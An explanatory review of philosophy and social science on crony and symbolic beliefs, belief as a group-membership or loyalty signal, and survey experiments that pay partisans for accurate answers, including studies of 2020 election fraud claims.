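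Williams's list also includes positive illusions, which are unrealistically favourable views of oneself, but these have a rival explanation. McKay and Dennett argue in *The Evolution of Misbelief* that evolution favoured such illusions because the false beliefs are themselves useful. They could be useful without impressing anybody, as the competitive swimmers' confidence may have been. So the range of findings a hypothesis could explain is only modest support for it, unless it explains each one better than the alternatives do.

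The comfort of wishful thinking doesn't depend on other people. A coffee drinker who doubts a study about coffee would feel the same comfort alone on a desert island. The socially adaptive beliefs in Williams's hypothesis benefit their holders only if other people react to them, so they should change when the audience does. They also need not be pleasant. Williams's examples include beliefs that demonise a rival group, and believing that one's neighbours are plotting is hardly comforting. He concludes that society could do little about self-deception if it protected people from painful facts, because reality will remain painful, whereas people can change social rewards.

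A philosopher may object that nobody can believe something just because they would be rewarded for it. Levy recounts Bernard Williams's classic argument for this. If I knew I had simply decided to believe a map was accurate, I would have no reason to think it matched the land, so I couldn't go on believing it. Someone offered £1,000 to believe that Paris is in Spain could say that it is, but couldn't believe it.

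Daniel Williams argues that people expect the reward unconsciously and that the belief seems to them to follow from the facts, so they never decide to adopt it. The debaters show how this could work. They looked for arguments on one side, found them, and became a little more convinced without deciding to. In later work, Williams proposes that people can bring themselves to believe only what they can find suitable reasons for. Nobody can find a respectable reason to think that Paris is in Spain, but there are whole books of reasons to think that the Earl of Oxford wrote *Hamlet*. Williams's essay adds that communities reward those who supply the reasons.

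People can't report an expectation of social reward that they are unaware of, which makes it harder to check whether they hold a belief for that reward. A researcher would have to change the audience and see whether the belief changes too.

### Are these beliefs at all?

In a note to *Crony Beliefs*, Simler says that what matters about beliefs is that we treat them as though they were true, but in his appendix he says that people happily ignore their crony beliefs when acting on them would be inconvenient. If somebody never acts as though a claim were true, perhaps they don't believe it.

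*Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition*, by the philosopher Evan Westra, discusses "Pizzagate", which has become a standard test case for such questions. Before the 2016 American election, millions of people accepted this theory, which held that senior Democrats were abusing children in the basement of Comet Ping Pong, a pizza restaurant in Washington. One man went there with a rifle to free the children, found none and gave himself up. The other believers mostly shared the story with one another, and some left the restaurant bad reviews on Google, which is a strange response for people who believe children are being tortured there.

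The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen would say that the man with the rifle had a different attitude from the rest. Van Leeuwen distinguishes factual belief, which guides people in every setting and changes with evidence whether they like it or not, from religious credence, which is closer to make-believe. A child who uses a stick as a sword still knows that it is a stick. Similarly, people act on a credence in certain settings to express who they are, but rely on factual beliefs in the rest of their lives. Van Leeuwen's evidence comes mainly from religion. In one study, Christians were more willing to bid in a charity auction on Sundays than on other days. In another, people were far more likely to pray for a cancer to go away than for a severed leg to grow back.

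In his 2021 book *Rationality*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that how much people care whether a belief is true depends on its subject. They apply what he calls the reality mindset to the things and people around them, and care whether those beliefs are true. They apply the mythology mindset to what lies beyond their experience, such as the distant past, remote places and the corridors of power. In this mindset they judge a story by whether it entertains, inspires or carries the right moral, and hardly ask whether it is literally true. On this view, people who believe in Pizzagate treat it as a story about how wicked the Democrats are.

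Westra considers the people who hear such claims, and argues that we use two concepts of belief when we think about others. We use the epistemic concept to track what someone takes to be true, so that we can predict what they will do, and the symbolic concept to track who they are and whose side they are on. Many American lawns have signs that begin "In this house, we believe" and list progressive principles, and "think" would sound oddly feeble in place of "believe". Westra also separates how confident someone is in a belief from how important it is to their identity. A person can be certain that Toronto is in Canada without caring about it, or build their life around a faith they often doubt.

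Experiments support Westra's claim about concepts. *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind* (Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo, 2025) reports three studies with 1,843 American adults. In one example, Jane has concluded from research that a Republican will win the next election, while Jack believes the same thing because of his political identity and his friends. Participants distinguished these two kinds of belief and predicted different behaviour from each kind of believer, even when both believed the same thing with the same certainty. This is direct evidence about how people see believers, but only indirect evidence that believers' minds contain two kinds of state, and Westra stays neutral on that.

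Levy thinks that Van Leeuwen and others count too many professed beliefs as make-believe. Ordinary beliefs also fail to guide action when their content is vague or hard to apply. Most people who accept the theory of evolution understand it only roughly, and may reason badly about viruses as a result, but they still believe it. Someone who gives more to charity on Sundays may just have been reminded of their beliefs. Relying on authority doesn't show that a belief is make-believe either, since a patient who trusts a doctor's diagnosis may rearrange her whole life around it.

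The same objection applies to Pinker, whom Levy does not discuss. People change their minds about viruses and distant galaxies when experts do, so being beyond most people's experience isn't enough to put a subject in the realm of myth.

Levy also explains other cases without appealing to make-believe. Some people who report a bizarre belief are lying to support their side or to amuse themselves, and others make up an answer because a pollster asked. After setting all of these cases aside, he accepts that a further group have what he and others call shmeliefs, imaginings that people mistake for beliefs. He thinks they usually begin as play. Someone enjoys hunting for clues and casting their own side as the heroes, and gradually forgets that it is a game. Friends join in, and the theory itself predicts that the authorities will deny it.

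When such people ask themselves whether they really believe the story, they think of a related claim that is easier to defend, such as that powerful people have covered up crimes before. They believe that with good reason, so they feel entitled to go back to the exciting version. Pizzagate is a good candidate for a shmelief because its meaning is clear enough that anyone who believed it would see that the children needed rescuing.

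These are the predictions that each writer's view implies for someone who sincerely says that children are captive in the restaurant:

| | What they do | What they infer | How they respond to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Leeuwen | Repeat the story among fellow believers, but attempt no rescue | Add to the story, while factual beliefs guide daily life | Keep the story, because evidence doesn't control a credence |
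| Pinker | Use the story to condemn the Democrats | Draw its moral and ignore its practical details | Treat checking as beside the point, though they check everyday claims |
| Westra | Show loyalty, which is all that fellow believers expect | Observers infer which side the person is on | Resist it, partly because fellow believers would treat a change of mind as betrayal |
| Levy, if it is a belief | Try to get the children out, or get someone else to | Conclude that the children are in danger now | Test the story and drop it if the basement is empty, unless a trusted source explains the result away |
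| Levy, if it is a shmelief | Collect clues, post and argue | Find hidden meanings everywhere | Treat bad news as another clue, or retreat to the milder claim |

The man with the rifle fits Levy's description of a believer. The others are harder to classify, because inaction is weak evidence of disbelief. Most people who read about real child abuse in another city also stay at home. They may be afraid, doubt they could help, or assume it is a job for the police. A believer in Pizzagate has another reason not to act, since the theory implies that powerful people would protect the abusers. The bad reviews are better evidence of disbelief, because they suggest the reviewers were thinking more about the restaurant's reputation than about any children.

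McKay and Dennett consider a similar question about positive illusions in *Evolving beliefs*, a reply to commentators. The philosopher Keith Frankish had suggested that such illusions may be policies that people choose to adopt rather than beliefs. An athlete can decide to act as if she will win without being sure that she will. Bernard Williams's argument would not apply to her decision, because people can choose a policy for its benefits.

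How we classify these states affects how we should treat the people who report them. Westra warns that outsiders often take another group's symbolic beliefs literally and conclude that its members are stupid or dishonest. Levy suggests that open incredulity may work better on shmeliefs than fact-checking. But telling sincere believers that they don't mean what they say would be insulting. It can also be dangerous to assume they don't, because anyone who took Pizzagate for a game would not have expected a man to turn up with a rifle.

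## How a belief can show which side someone is on

The bad reviews people left for Comet Ping Pong made it clear which side they were on, whether or not they believed the story about the restaurant's basement. Many beliefs reveal something about the people who hold them. For example, a man who knows that the price of hay has doubled probably keeps horses. The social explanation goes further and claims that people hold some beliefs because of what those beliefs show to others.

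The philosopher Eric Funkhouser thinks that such beliefs are literally signals. He published a general definition of a signal in 2017, meant to cover bacteria and peacocks as well as people, and he applies it to the mind in *Evolutionary psychology, learning, and belief signaling* (2021). A belief is a signal if it meets three conditions:

1. Evolution, culture or the person's own learning has shaped it to communicate information.
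2. It does this by being something that other people can detect.
3. Its purpose is to change how those people behave.

The belief about hay fails the first condition. The woman whose friends all accept climate science is a harder case. Her belief is a signal if their approval sustains it, and otherwise only a clue. Her conversations with them would sound the same in both cases.

A belief can be a signal only among creatures that work out what others believe, which children start to do at about 15 months. A peacock's tail is a simpler signal, because a peahen can respond to it without knowing anything about his mind. The audience for a belief also needs background knowledge. In the United States, doubting climate change suggests that someone is a Republican, but a visitor who knew nothing about American parties would not draw that conclusion. Funkhouser rules out as signals beliefs that people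 seldom discuss, such as which route home from work is best. He expects beliefs to act as signals where people need to know whom to trust or work with. For example, someone who believes in returning favours makes a more attractive partner.

A signal can mislead even when nobody lies. A person may sincerely doubt climate change and still be an unreliable Republican.

Neil Levy found Funkhouser's case persuasive but too narrow. In *Showing our seams* (2018), he objected that it left out signals to oneself. For example, a man who wants to think of himself as tough-minded might believe a bleak theory because believing it reassures him that he is. Levy also objected that it left out states short of full belief, which he thinks have a better claim than Funkhouser's signalling beliefs to be a distinct psychological kind. Funkhouser has since allowed for signals to oneself, which may raise self-esteem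 or motivation, but he still regards the beliefs he describes as full beliefs that affect how people vote.

A belief that only reassures its holder is not a crony belief in Simler's sense, because the reassurance doesn't depend on an audience. Levy's point about half-beliefs matters less here, because listeners respond to what someone says and often can't tell how fully they believe it.

### Membership and commitment

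A membership signal shows which group someone belongs to, while a commitment signal shows how firmly they are tied to it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also discusses identity signals separately from costly ones. People use identity signals to decide whether to approach, flee, attack or ignore a stranger.

A signal of membership can take little effort when both sides want it to be accurate. Brusse, Handfield and Zollman (2022), in *Explaining costly religious practices*, give the example of people looking for others with the same expectations about marriage and raising children. Taking part in the same religious practices is a quick way to show that they share these expectations. Someone who faked it would gain little, and might end up married to a person who wanted a different sort of family.

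Loyalty is harder to show because disloyal people gain by claiming it. Anyone can promise to stand by the group, so a promise is weak evidence. In his essay for Cardiff University, Funkhouser suggests that someone might believe in the Trinity because it communicates a Christian identity, or believe that a vaccine is ineffective because it shows loyalty to Donald Trump. The vaccine belief can show commitment better, because a person who acts on it gives up protection against a disease.

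### Why a sensible claim makes a poor badge

A shibboleth is a word or custom that reveals outsiders because they get it wrong. In his 2012 essay *Religious Beliefs are Shibboleths*, Simler argues that religious beliefs have to be strange, because only strange beliefs can distinguish members from everyone else.

Suppose, for example, that one person in ten belongs to a certain sect. Of its members, 95 per cent believe that people should treat each other with respect, but so do 90 per cent of outsiders. If a stranger expresses this belief, the chance that he is a member rises only from 10 per cent to 10.5 per cent (0.095 / 0.905). Suppose also that 60 per cent of members believe the sect's founder could talk to fish, but only 1 per cent of outsiders do. A stranger who expresses that belief has an 87 per cent chance of being a member (0.06 / 0.069), even though many members don't hold it.

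The belief about fish is a good badge because outsiders rarely hold it. A true belief that only members held would work just as well at first. But if members could show outsiders good evidence for it, outsiders would start to believe it too, and it would no longer set members apart. An absurd claim is less likely to spread this way.

Simler compares religion with baseball. There is no substantive reason to prefer the Oakland A's to the Los Angeles Dodgers, so supporting one team shows loyalty to a place. If the Dodgers gave $100 to anyone who wore their shirt, wearing it would show only that a person wanted the money. Good evidence for a belief has the same effect as the money, because it gives people a reason to accept the belief even if they don't care about the group.

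Simler explains that a group can keep such beliefs partly because most of them make no checkable predictions and don't lead to obviously harmful behaviour. Members may also punish anyone who doubts the belief, and anyone who fails to punish a doubter.

He goes too far in calling religious beliefs "necessarily crazy". He admits that many of them, such as the duty to treat fellow members with respect, have practical uses and are not badges. He says that most people's religion comes from their upbringing, whatever reasons they give for it later. If children absorb what their parents teach, a strange doctrine could last for centuries without anyone holding it to show loyalty.

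In *Signalling, commitment, and strategic absurdities* (2022), Daniel Williams proposes that groups often embrace beliefs that outsiders consider absurd because doing so shows commitment. The outsiders' contempt helps the signal work, because a person they ridicule has fewer other groups to join, so his own group can rely on him more. Game theorists call this burning bridges, after the general who destroys the bridge behind his army so that it can't retreat. Insulting a rival group can have the same effect as holding an absurd belief. The belief need only look absurd to outsiders, and on Williams's account the members sincerely hold it.

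### When a costly belief proves loyalty

A commitment signal works if it costs a loyal member less than acceptance by the group is worth, and costs an opportunist more.

Suppose a society of people who think the Earl of Oxford wrote Shakespeare's plays gives its members friendship, introductions and small grants, together worth £1,000 to each member. To join, a newcomer has to sign a public letter calling professors of English literature frauds. One applicant is a devoted believer in the Oxford theory, who would lose £300 worth of goodwill from other friends by signing. The other is a lecturer in English who wants only the grant and would lose £3,000 worth of teaching work. The believer signs and the lecturer doesn't, so the society can trust those who sign.

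If the lecturer had retired, signing would cost him only £200, so he would sign too, and the society could no longer tell from the letter who is loyal. The signal also fails if outsiders become so hostile that even the doubter would lose more than £1,000 by signing. All these figures are invented.

| | Doubter's gain from signing | Lecturer's gain from signing | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | £1,000 − £300 = £700 | £1,000 − £3,000 = −£2,000 | Only the doubter |
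| The lecturer has retired | £1,000 − £300 = £700 | £1,000 − £200 = £800 | Both |
| Outsiders are more hostile | £1,000 − £1,500 = −£500 | £1,000 − £3,000 = −£2,000 | Neither |

A signal can also work when everyone gives up the same amount to send it, but loyal members gain more from being accepted. Brusse and colleagues use the example of a church collection, where the congregation can see who gives. A gift of £50 may be worthwhile for someone who will live among these people for years and need their help, but not for someone who plans to leave next month.

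An honest signal need not burden loyal members much. A prison gang's tattoo does little harm to a man who stays in the gang, but it could get him killed if he tried to join a rival one, so only men who intend to stay will get it. An insulting belief about a rival group can work the same way, because someone who never wanted the rivals' friendship loses little by holding it. The belief may therefore show that a person has nowhere else to go, rather than that he is fond of the group.

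In four studies with 1,440 Americans, Lang and colleagues tested whether costly signals bring cooperative people together. Participants played a public goods game, deciding how much to contribute to a shared pot, while their groups competed for resources. Costly signals sorted the more cooperative players into the same groups, but this effect disappeared when the researchers assigned people to send the signals. This suggests that signalling reveals a willingness to cooperate but doesn't create it.

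Signals that required a small sacrifice sorted people better than signals that required a large one, although the researchers had expected the opposite from the theory. One possible reason is that a large sacrifice puts off loyal people as well as opportunists, as in the last row of the table. If so, the most absurd belief would not be the best signal of commitment.

Sacrifices made for a belief may also spread it by persuading other people that it is true. Brusse and colleagues describe a theory of "credibility enhancing displays", in which such sacrifices are evidence of sincerity. On this theory, churchgoers who see others give money away conclude that the givers really do expect a reward in heaven, and then find the belief easier to accept themselves.

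### How a statement becomes a badge

The Oxford society chose its own test, but no committee chooses most badges. *The origin and function of arbitrary signals* (Wernerfelt, 2024) models how an action with no logical connection to a cause can come to stand for it. Its examples are men wearing their hair long in the 1960s, women smoking Virginia Slims in the 1970s, and people claiming that Donald Trump's opponents stole the 2020 presidential election. Many other actions could have served just as well, and these three worked as badges only because other people used them that way.

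The process starts with a few pioneers. Long hair began among little-known New York beatniks and caught on when popular rock musicians adopted it, while the makers of Virginia Slims paid for advertisements that linked the cigarette to women's equality. Other people then decide whether to copy the pioneers. In the model, a person's payoff from making a statement is:

*α* + (*θ* × *β*) − *γ*

Here *α* is the pleasure of expressing support for the cause (negative for its opponents), *β* is the attraction of the "club" of people who make the statement, *θ* is how much this person values belonging to it, and *γ* is the harm done by other people's disdain. As more people make the statement, *β* rises, and *γ* falls because fewer people are left to look down on the club's members.

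In Wernerfelt's worked example, half the population supports the cause (*α* = 1, *θ* = 2) and half opposes it (*α* = −1, *θ* = 1). The values of *β* and *γ* in this table are chosen to fit the three cases he describes:

| | Opponent's payoff | Supporter's payoff | Who makes the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *β* = 1, *γ* = 1 | −1 + 1 − 1 = −1 | 1 + 2 − 1 = 2 | Supporters only |
| *β* = 3, *γ* = 1 | −1 + 3 − 1 = 1 | 1 + 6 − 1 = 6 | Everyone |
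| *β* = 1, *γ* = 4 | −1 + 1 − 4 = −4 | 1 + 2 − 4 = −1 | Nobody |

The statement shows which side someone is on only in the first case. In the second, the group is so attractive that opponents join too. Wernerfelt uses this to explain why long hair lost its meaning. By the 1970s it was just fashionable, and many conservative men wore it. In the third, disdain is so strong that even supporters keep quiet. Disapproval therefore has to be strong enough to put off opponents but not supporters.

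Some people can avoid disapproval by making the statement only to friends who agree. Wernerfelt shows that a badge can survive this as long as most of its users are still supporters. He also predicts that people with the strongest feelings about the cause will adopt a badge first, so the average user will care less about it over time. He presents no data on any of his predictions.

In Wernerfelt's model, a statement can show which side someone is on because some people disapprove of it. The statement doesn't have to be false, although Wernerfelt writes that election denial can work as a signal only because it is. Long hair can be a signal even though it is neither true nor false, and a true claim that half the country thought foolish would work as well as a false one. A claim's use as a signal is therefore not evidence that it is false.

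The model also applies whether or not people believe what they say, so it can explain why a claim spreads among a politician's supporters but can't show whether any of them hold a crony belief. Wernerfelt accepts that people probably prefer making true statements. He cites a working paper by Ghezae and colleagues, which reports that partisans neither expect nor receive reputational rewards for sharing falsehoods rather than truths online. That is a problem for any theory that groups reward falsehood in particular.

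### The "Who said what?" experiments

If conspiracy theories are good signals of group membership, people who hear someone express one should quickly sort the speaker into a group. Mus, Bor and Petersen believed they were the first to test this, in *Do conspiracy theories efficiently signal coalition membership?* (2022). Michael Bang Petersen was sympathetic to the idea, having argued with his co-authors in *Evolutionary Psychology of Conflict and Functions of Falsehood* (2020) that false beliefs serve some social purposes better than true ones.

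Participants saw photographs of eight young men, four black and four white, each with a statement about the environment. Four statements called for more environmental protection and four for less, with two black and two white speakers on each side. Participants then spent a minute listing countries, to stop them from rehearsing what they had read. Finally, they took a surprise test in which they had to match each statement to the man who had made it.

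The researchers looked at the mistakes, because someone who has mentally grouped the speakers by their views will tend to confuse one environmentalist with another. For any statement, three of the wrong answers are men on the same side as the real speaker and four are men on the other side, so random guessing would produce four errors across sides for every three within them. To correct for this, the researchers multiplied the errors across sides by 0.75 before subtracting them from the errors within sides. A score above zero means that people grouped the speakers by their views. The same method measures whether people grouped the speakers by race.

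In a pilot study, 120 Americans grouped the speakers both by race and by their views on the environment. Mus and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether conspiracy theories would strengthen the grouping by views. They also predicted that grouping by race would weaken, because earlier experiments had found that people pay less attention to race when they can see a more relevant alliance, such as membership of a basketball team.

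The first main study had 1,147 participants. Half read statements that gave ordinary reasons, and half read statements in which both sides gave conspiratorial reasons. Grouping by race was weaker with conspiratorial reasons, as predicted, but grouping by views was not stronger. The researchers wondered whether participants had put all eight speakers into a single group of conspiracy theorists. In the second study, with 1,195 participants, only one side gave conspiratorial reasons, but neither prediction held.

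| Strength of grouping (0 means none) | By views on the environment | By race |
|---|---|---|
| First study, ordinary reasons | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| First study, conspiratorial reasons on both sides | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Second study, ordinary reasons | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Second study, conspiratorial reasons on one side | 0.21 | 0.45 |

Only the fall in grouping by race in the first study was statistically significant. The rise from 0.15 to 0.21 in the second study was in the predicted direction but could easily be due to chance.

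The experiments support the idea that people treat opinions as signs of which side someone is on, but not the further idea that a conspiracy theory is a better sign than an ordinary opinion. However, the test may have been too weak to show a difference. In a preliminary check, readers rated how conspiratorial the statements were, giving the conspiratorial ones an average of 5.4 and the ordinary ones 4.4, which is not a large gap. Mus and colleagues also point out that the environment divided their participants less than party politics did.

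Another difficulty is that every statement made the speaker's position on the environment clear before giving a reason, so participants already knew which side he was on and the conspiracy theory could add little. According to the burning-bridges argument, the conspiracy theory should have shown how loyal he was to that side, but a test of which speakers participants confuse with each other can't measure loyalty. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the idea that conspiracy theories signal membership than against the idea that they signal commitment.

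### Telling a badge from a mistake

People can also believe absurd things through ordinary error, for example by trusting a source that is wrong. In the Hear This Idea interview *Dan Williams on Political Misinformation, Self-Delusion, and Signalling*, Williams suggests four features to expect of a belief that works as a signal. He thinks no single feature is enough to show that a belief works this way, but all four together would make a strong case.

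A signalling belief should be specific to one group, and outsiders should have little reason to hold it. Fitting this pattern is weak evidence by itself that a belief is a signal, because people who all follow the same misleading newspaper would also share beliefs that nobody else holds.

People who hold a belief to show which side they are on are also likely to tell others about it, since a belief that nobody knows about can't impress anyone. This distinguishes their beliefs from mistakes that people keep to themselves, but not from sincere alarm. Someone who wrongly thinks the town's water is poisoned will also tell as many people as possible.

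Signalling beliefs should have unusually little effect on what people do and on their other beliefs. Williams gives the example of religious people who believe that sinners face eternal punishment, yet go on sinning and spend little time warning others. Weakness of will could explain some of this, since many smokers sincerely believe that smoking kills and smoke anyway. It explains less well why the believers spend so little time warning others, since many smokers do tell their children not to start.

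The belief should also be most common among people with the greatest need to prove their loyalty, such as those with low status in the group. A false belief that comes only from a misleading newspaper should instead be most common among the paper's most regular readers, whatever their status. If the belief is a signal, people with a less secure place in the group should be more likely to hold it than others who read the paper just as often.

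## What happens when people are paid to answer accurately

When a Republican tells a pollster that unemployment rose under a Democratic president, she may believe it, or she may not believe it and say it only to support her party. Political scientists call the second case expressive responding, and Yudkowsky would call it cheering.

People can cheer for their party in a survey by giving answers they know are wrong, because nothing happens to them if they do. If researchers pay for correct answers, cheering costs them money, so they have a reason to stop. Democrats' and Republicans' answers should then move closer together. People who believe what they say should answer as before, since they expect to be paid for it.

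*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2013) reports two experiments that tested this. In October 2008, 419 Democrats and Republicans answered ten political questions, such as whether unemployment had risen under George W. Bush, how many American soldiers had died in Iraq, and how old Barack Obama was. They had 20 seconds for each question, which left little time to look anything up. About half of them, chosen at random, earned an entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate for each correct answer. The researchers estimate that a correct answer was worth about 17 cents.

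Each answer received a score from 0 (most favourable to Republicans) to 1 (most favourable to Democrats). On the eight questions where the unpaid Democrats and Republicans clearly differed, the average gap between them was 11.8 per cent of the scale. Among those with a chance of the prize, the gap was 5.3 per cent, or 55 per cent smaller.

The second experiment, in 2012, involved 795 Democrats and Republicans from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. They answered by moving a slider whose bar covered a fifth of the scale, and an answer counted as correct if the bar overlapped the true figure. One group received a flat 50 cents. Another received between 10 cents and $1 for each correct answer. A third group had the same offer but could also choose "don't know" for between a fifth and a third of the payment for a correct answer.

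| What earned money | Gap between the parties, as a share of the scale | Equivalent gap on the question about unemployment under Bush |
|---|---|---|
| Answering at all | 14.5% | 0.9 percentage points |
| Correct answers | 5.8% | 0.4 percentage points |
| Correct answers and "don't know" | 2.8% | 0.2 percentage points |

Paying people for correct answers reduced the gap by 60 per cent, and also paying them for answering "don't know" brought the reduction to 80 per cent. Even 10 cents for a correct answer cut the gap by more than half.

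The researchers paid for "don't know" because paying only for correct answers can't stop everyone from cheering. Suppose that supporting her party is worth 5 cents to a Democrat, and that a correct answer earns 50 cents. If she has two choices and thinks the answer that flatters her party is only 30 per cent likely to be right, switching to the other raises her expected winnings by 20 cents (0.4 × 50), so she switches. If she has no idea which is right, switching gains her nothing, so she cheers. With the slider, a blind guess had about a one in five chance of winning the 50 cents, so it was worth 10 cents, or 15 with the pleasure of cheering. Saying "don't know" paid a third of 50 cents, or nearly 17 cents, so she would choose that instead.

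When people could earn money by answering "don't know", they did so 48 per cent of the time. Bullock and colleagues conclude that many people had been giving their party's answer while aware that they didn't know the truth. But the further fall in the gap between the parties was almost automatic, because the scoring put every "don't know" at the same point on the scale for both parties. If 48 per cent of answers move to that point, a gap of 5.8 per cent shrinks to about 3 per cent (0.52 × 5.8), even if the remaining answers are as partisan as before. So people who still gave an answer seem to have disagreed about as much as before.

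### Cheering, guessing or thinking harder

A partisan guess is different from a lie. A Republican who has never seen the unemployment figures might say that unemployment rose under Joe Biden because she thinks Democrats manage the economy badly. She is guessing, but she may sincerely think her answer is the most likely one.

Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025), in *A Measurement Gap?*, argue that such guesses explain much of the difference between the parties in commercial polls. In 2017 they asked nine questions about disputed facts, including where Obama was born and whether the climate is warming. In the version most like a commercial poll, people were 35 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the truth suited their party. In another version, they offered a "don't know" option and told people it was fine not to know. The difference fell to 21 points, although nobody was paid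 for accuracy. Counting only the correct answers that people felt confident about roughly halved the remaining difference.

Payment may also make people think harder. Malka and Adelman, in *Expressive Survey Responding* (2022), reviewed 12 articles on the subject and point out that people often answer after a brief search of memory, which may turn up mostly what suits their party. Someone who searches longer because money is at stake might change her mind rather than drop a pretence. She might also give whatever answer she thinks the researchers consider correct. Malka and Adelman add that payment did not make answers more accurate in Bullock and colleagues' experiments, which weakens the case that many people knew the truth and were hiding it.

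The fall in the gap is therefore only a rough measure of cheering. It includes changes that come from people guessing or reconsidering their answers, and it leaves out anyone who enjoys cheering more than the money.

### Larger disagreements

Malka and Adelman also object that the early experiments asked about facts on which the parties barely disagreed. In a later study they describe, Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar asked about heated subjects, such as whether millions of people voted illegally in 2016. The parties were 30 to 50 percentage points apart on most of these questions, and payment reduced the gaps by only about a third on average. When the same researchers asked about the origins and dangers of Covid-19, paying up to $1 for a correct answer made no difference.

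The clearest evidence of cheering comes from a study by Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks. They showed people photographs of the crowds at Obama's inauguration in 2009 and Donald Trump's in 2017, and asked which showed more people. Trump's crowd was obviously smaller, yet 15 per cent of Trump voters chose it, compared with 2 per cent of Hillary Clinton's voters and 3 per cent of people who hadn't voted. It is hard to believe that so many Trump voters misread the photographs, but most Trump voters did not choose his crowd.

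PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias* summarises a 2026 review in which the political scientist Matthew Graham reanalysed 44 studies. On average, payments and other methods of discouraging expressive responding (answering to show support for a party rather than to report a belief) reduced the differences between the parties by about 25 per cent. Graham found no sign that strong partisans responded expressively more than weak ones, although most theories predict that they would.

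Results vary a lot by topic. After Trump returned to office in 2025, Republicans suddenly became more optimistic about the economy and Democrats more pessimistic, which looked like a show of party loyalty. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) describes how Graham offered people $2 for correctly predicting economic figures that hadn't been published yet. The gap between the parties was 0.44 standard deviations without the payment and 0.38 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who could win the money did spend longer on the questions, so the offer had some effect.

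Malka and Adelman doubt that cheering is harmless even where it occurs. In the 2008 experiment, people whose unpaid answers were one standard deviation more favourable to Democrats were 22 percentage points more likely to intend to vote for Obama. With paid answers, the difference was 13 points. They infer that unpaid answers are a better guide to the loyalties that decide votes. Someone who privately admits an awkward fact about her party can usually find another reason to support the party, for instance by deciding that the president isn't responsible for the economy.

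### Did people mean what they said about the 2020 election?

After Trump lost the 2020 election, many Republicans told pollsters that fraud had decided it, and some commentators suspected that they were only showing support for him. In *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, Graham and Yair (2022) investigated this in four surveys between November 2020 and September 2021. They couldn't simply pay for the correct answer, because people who distrusted the official result might have said whatever they thought the researchers believed.

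One method was to ask people for honesty. Before the question about fraud, some people read a request to say what they believed to be true, whatever their feelings. Others also read that people sometimes choose answers they don't believe in order to say something good or bad about a politician. Neither message clearly changed Republicans' answers. Letting people say beforehand that electing Biden was the wrong decision didn't clearly change them either, though it should have reduced reports of fraud if people were using the question to complain about the result.

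Graham and Yair also ran a list experiment, which lets people answer without revealing their own view. Some participants saw four statements, such as "I voted in the election", and reported only how many they agreed with. Others saw the same four plus a fifth statement, that Biden won only because of fraud. For example, if the first group agreed with 1.2 statements on average and the second with 1.7, about half of the second group must have agreed with the fifth. The experiment estimated that 53 per cent of Republicans believed fraud had decided the election, compared with 55 per cent who said so when asked directly. The margin of error was about 10 points either way, so the experiment could have missed a modest amount of cheering.

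Graham and Yair let people bet on predictions that Trump's allies were making. In late November 2020, 26.6 per cent of Republicans said that Trump would be president on 21 January. The researchers then offered everyone a choice of two tickets for a $100 draw, one that could win only if Trump was president on that date and one that could win only if Biden was. Only 20.9 per cent of Republicans chose the Trump ticket, so about a fifth of those who had predicted his success apparently didn't expect it. In July 2021, there were rumours that Trump would return to office by the end of August. Among Republicans who were asked without a bet, 14.9 per cent predicted that he would. Among those who instead chose a ticket for a $500 draw, 14.5 per cent bet that he would.

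Each draw had so many people in it that a ticket was worth only about 10 cents on average. The small stakes don't fully explain the result, though, because 10 cents had been enough to change many answers in Bullock and colleagues' second experiment.

A more serious problem is that people bet on whether Trump would return, not on whether there had been fraud. In the July survey, 55 per cent of Republicans said that fraud had decided the election, but only about 15 per cent expected Trump back by the end of August. We can therefore learn little from the bets about the other 40 per cent. Some people may also have predicted his return by clicking carelessly, since 7.6 per cent of Democrats predicted it too. Paying people wouldn't correct their answers if they weren't reading the question.

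About half of the Republicans who blamed fraud said it had "definitely" decided the election and the other half said "probably", so sincere belief did not always mean certainty. The published version of the study, *Expressive Responding and Belief in 2020 Election Fraud* (2024), adds a third honesty message and also concludes that nearly everyone who endorsed the claim believed it.

Fahey reached a similar result in February 2022 with 1,496 Republicans, 57 per cent of whom said Trump was the legitimate winner. Asking people to promise to answer honestly made no clear difference. Letting them first give their opinion of Trump slightly increased the number of false claims they accepted, perhaps because it reminded them of their loyalty to him. Fahey offered no money, so people who were answering to show support for Trump may have kept doing so.

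Garrett, Bond and Nisbet (2025), in *Self-Reported Exposure and Beliefs About Misinformation Across a U.S. Presidential Election Cycle*, took another approach and invented the falsehoods. They surveyed the same people eight times during and after the 2020 campaign, using matched pairs of false stories, one critical of Democrats and one of Republicans. Nobody could have heard these stories before, but a person who wanted to help their own side could still claim to have heard, and to believe, the one about the other party. People accepted stories about their own party and the other at similar rates, which suggests that such cheering was fairly rare.

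*Do People Really Believe the Election Falsehoods They Share?*, a summary from Nisbet's research centre, CCPP, reports that partisan bias grew as Election Day approached and fell quickly afterwards. The centre attributes the rise to motivated reasoning, though more cheering could produce the same pattern. The invented stories are also an imperfect test of cheering, because nobody had yet used them to signal party loyalty. Someone might repeat a familiar slogan about a stolen election without believing it, yet see no point in endorsing a story that none of their friends had mentioned.

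### What payment cannot detect

Even if payment removed every lie and guess from a survey, most crony beliefs would remain, because they are usually sincere. Suppose a voter whose friends all support policy A has come to believe it is the better policy. If a researcher offers her 50 cents for the right answer, she will say A. A manufacturer who has studied both policies to plan his costs, and who also favours A, will give the same answer.

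Payment can therefore help to separate what people say from what they believe, but it can't separate crony beliefs from merit beliefs. It rewards people for reporting what they think, whatever led them to think it. Bets about AI have the same limitation. To find out whether social reward sustains a belief, a researcher has to change the reward and leave the evidence alone. The social explanation predicts these results:

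| Why someone gives their party's answer | Payment for correct answers | Payment for "don't know" as well | A different social reward, with the same evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows better, but is cheering | Changes the answer | Changes the answer | Changes the answer |
| Doesn't know, and guesses in the party's favour | Keeps the answer | Says "don't know" | May change the answer |
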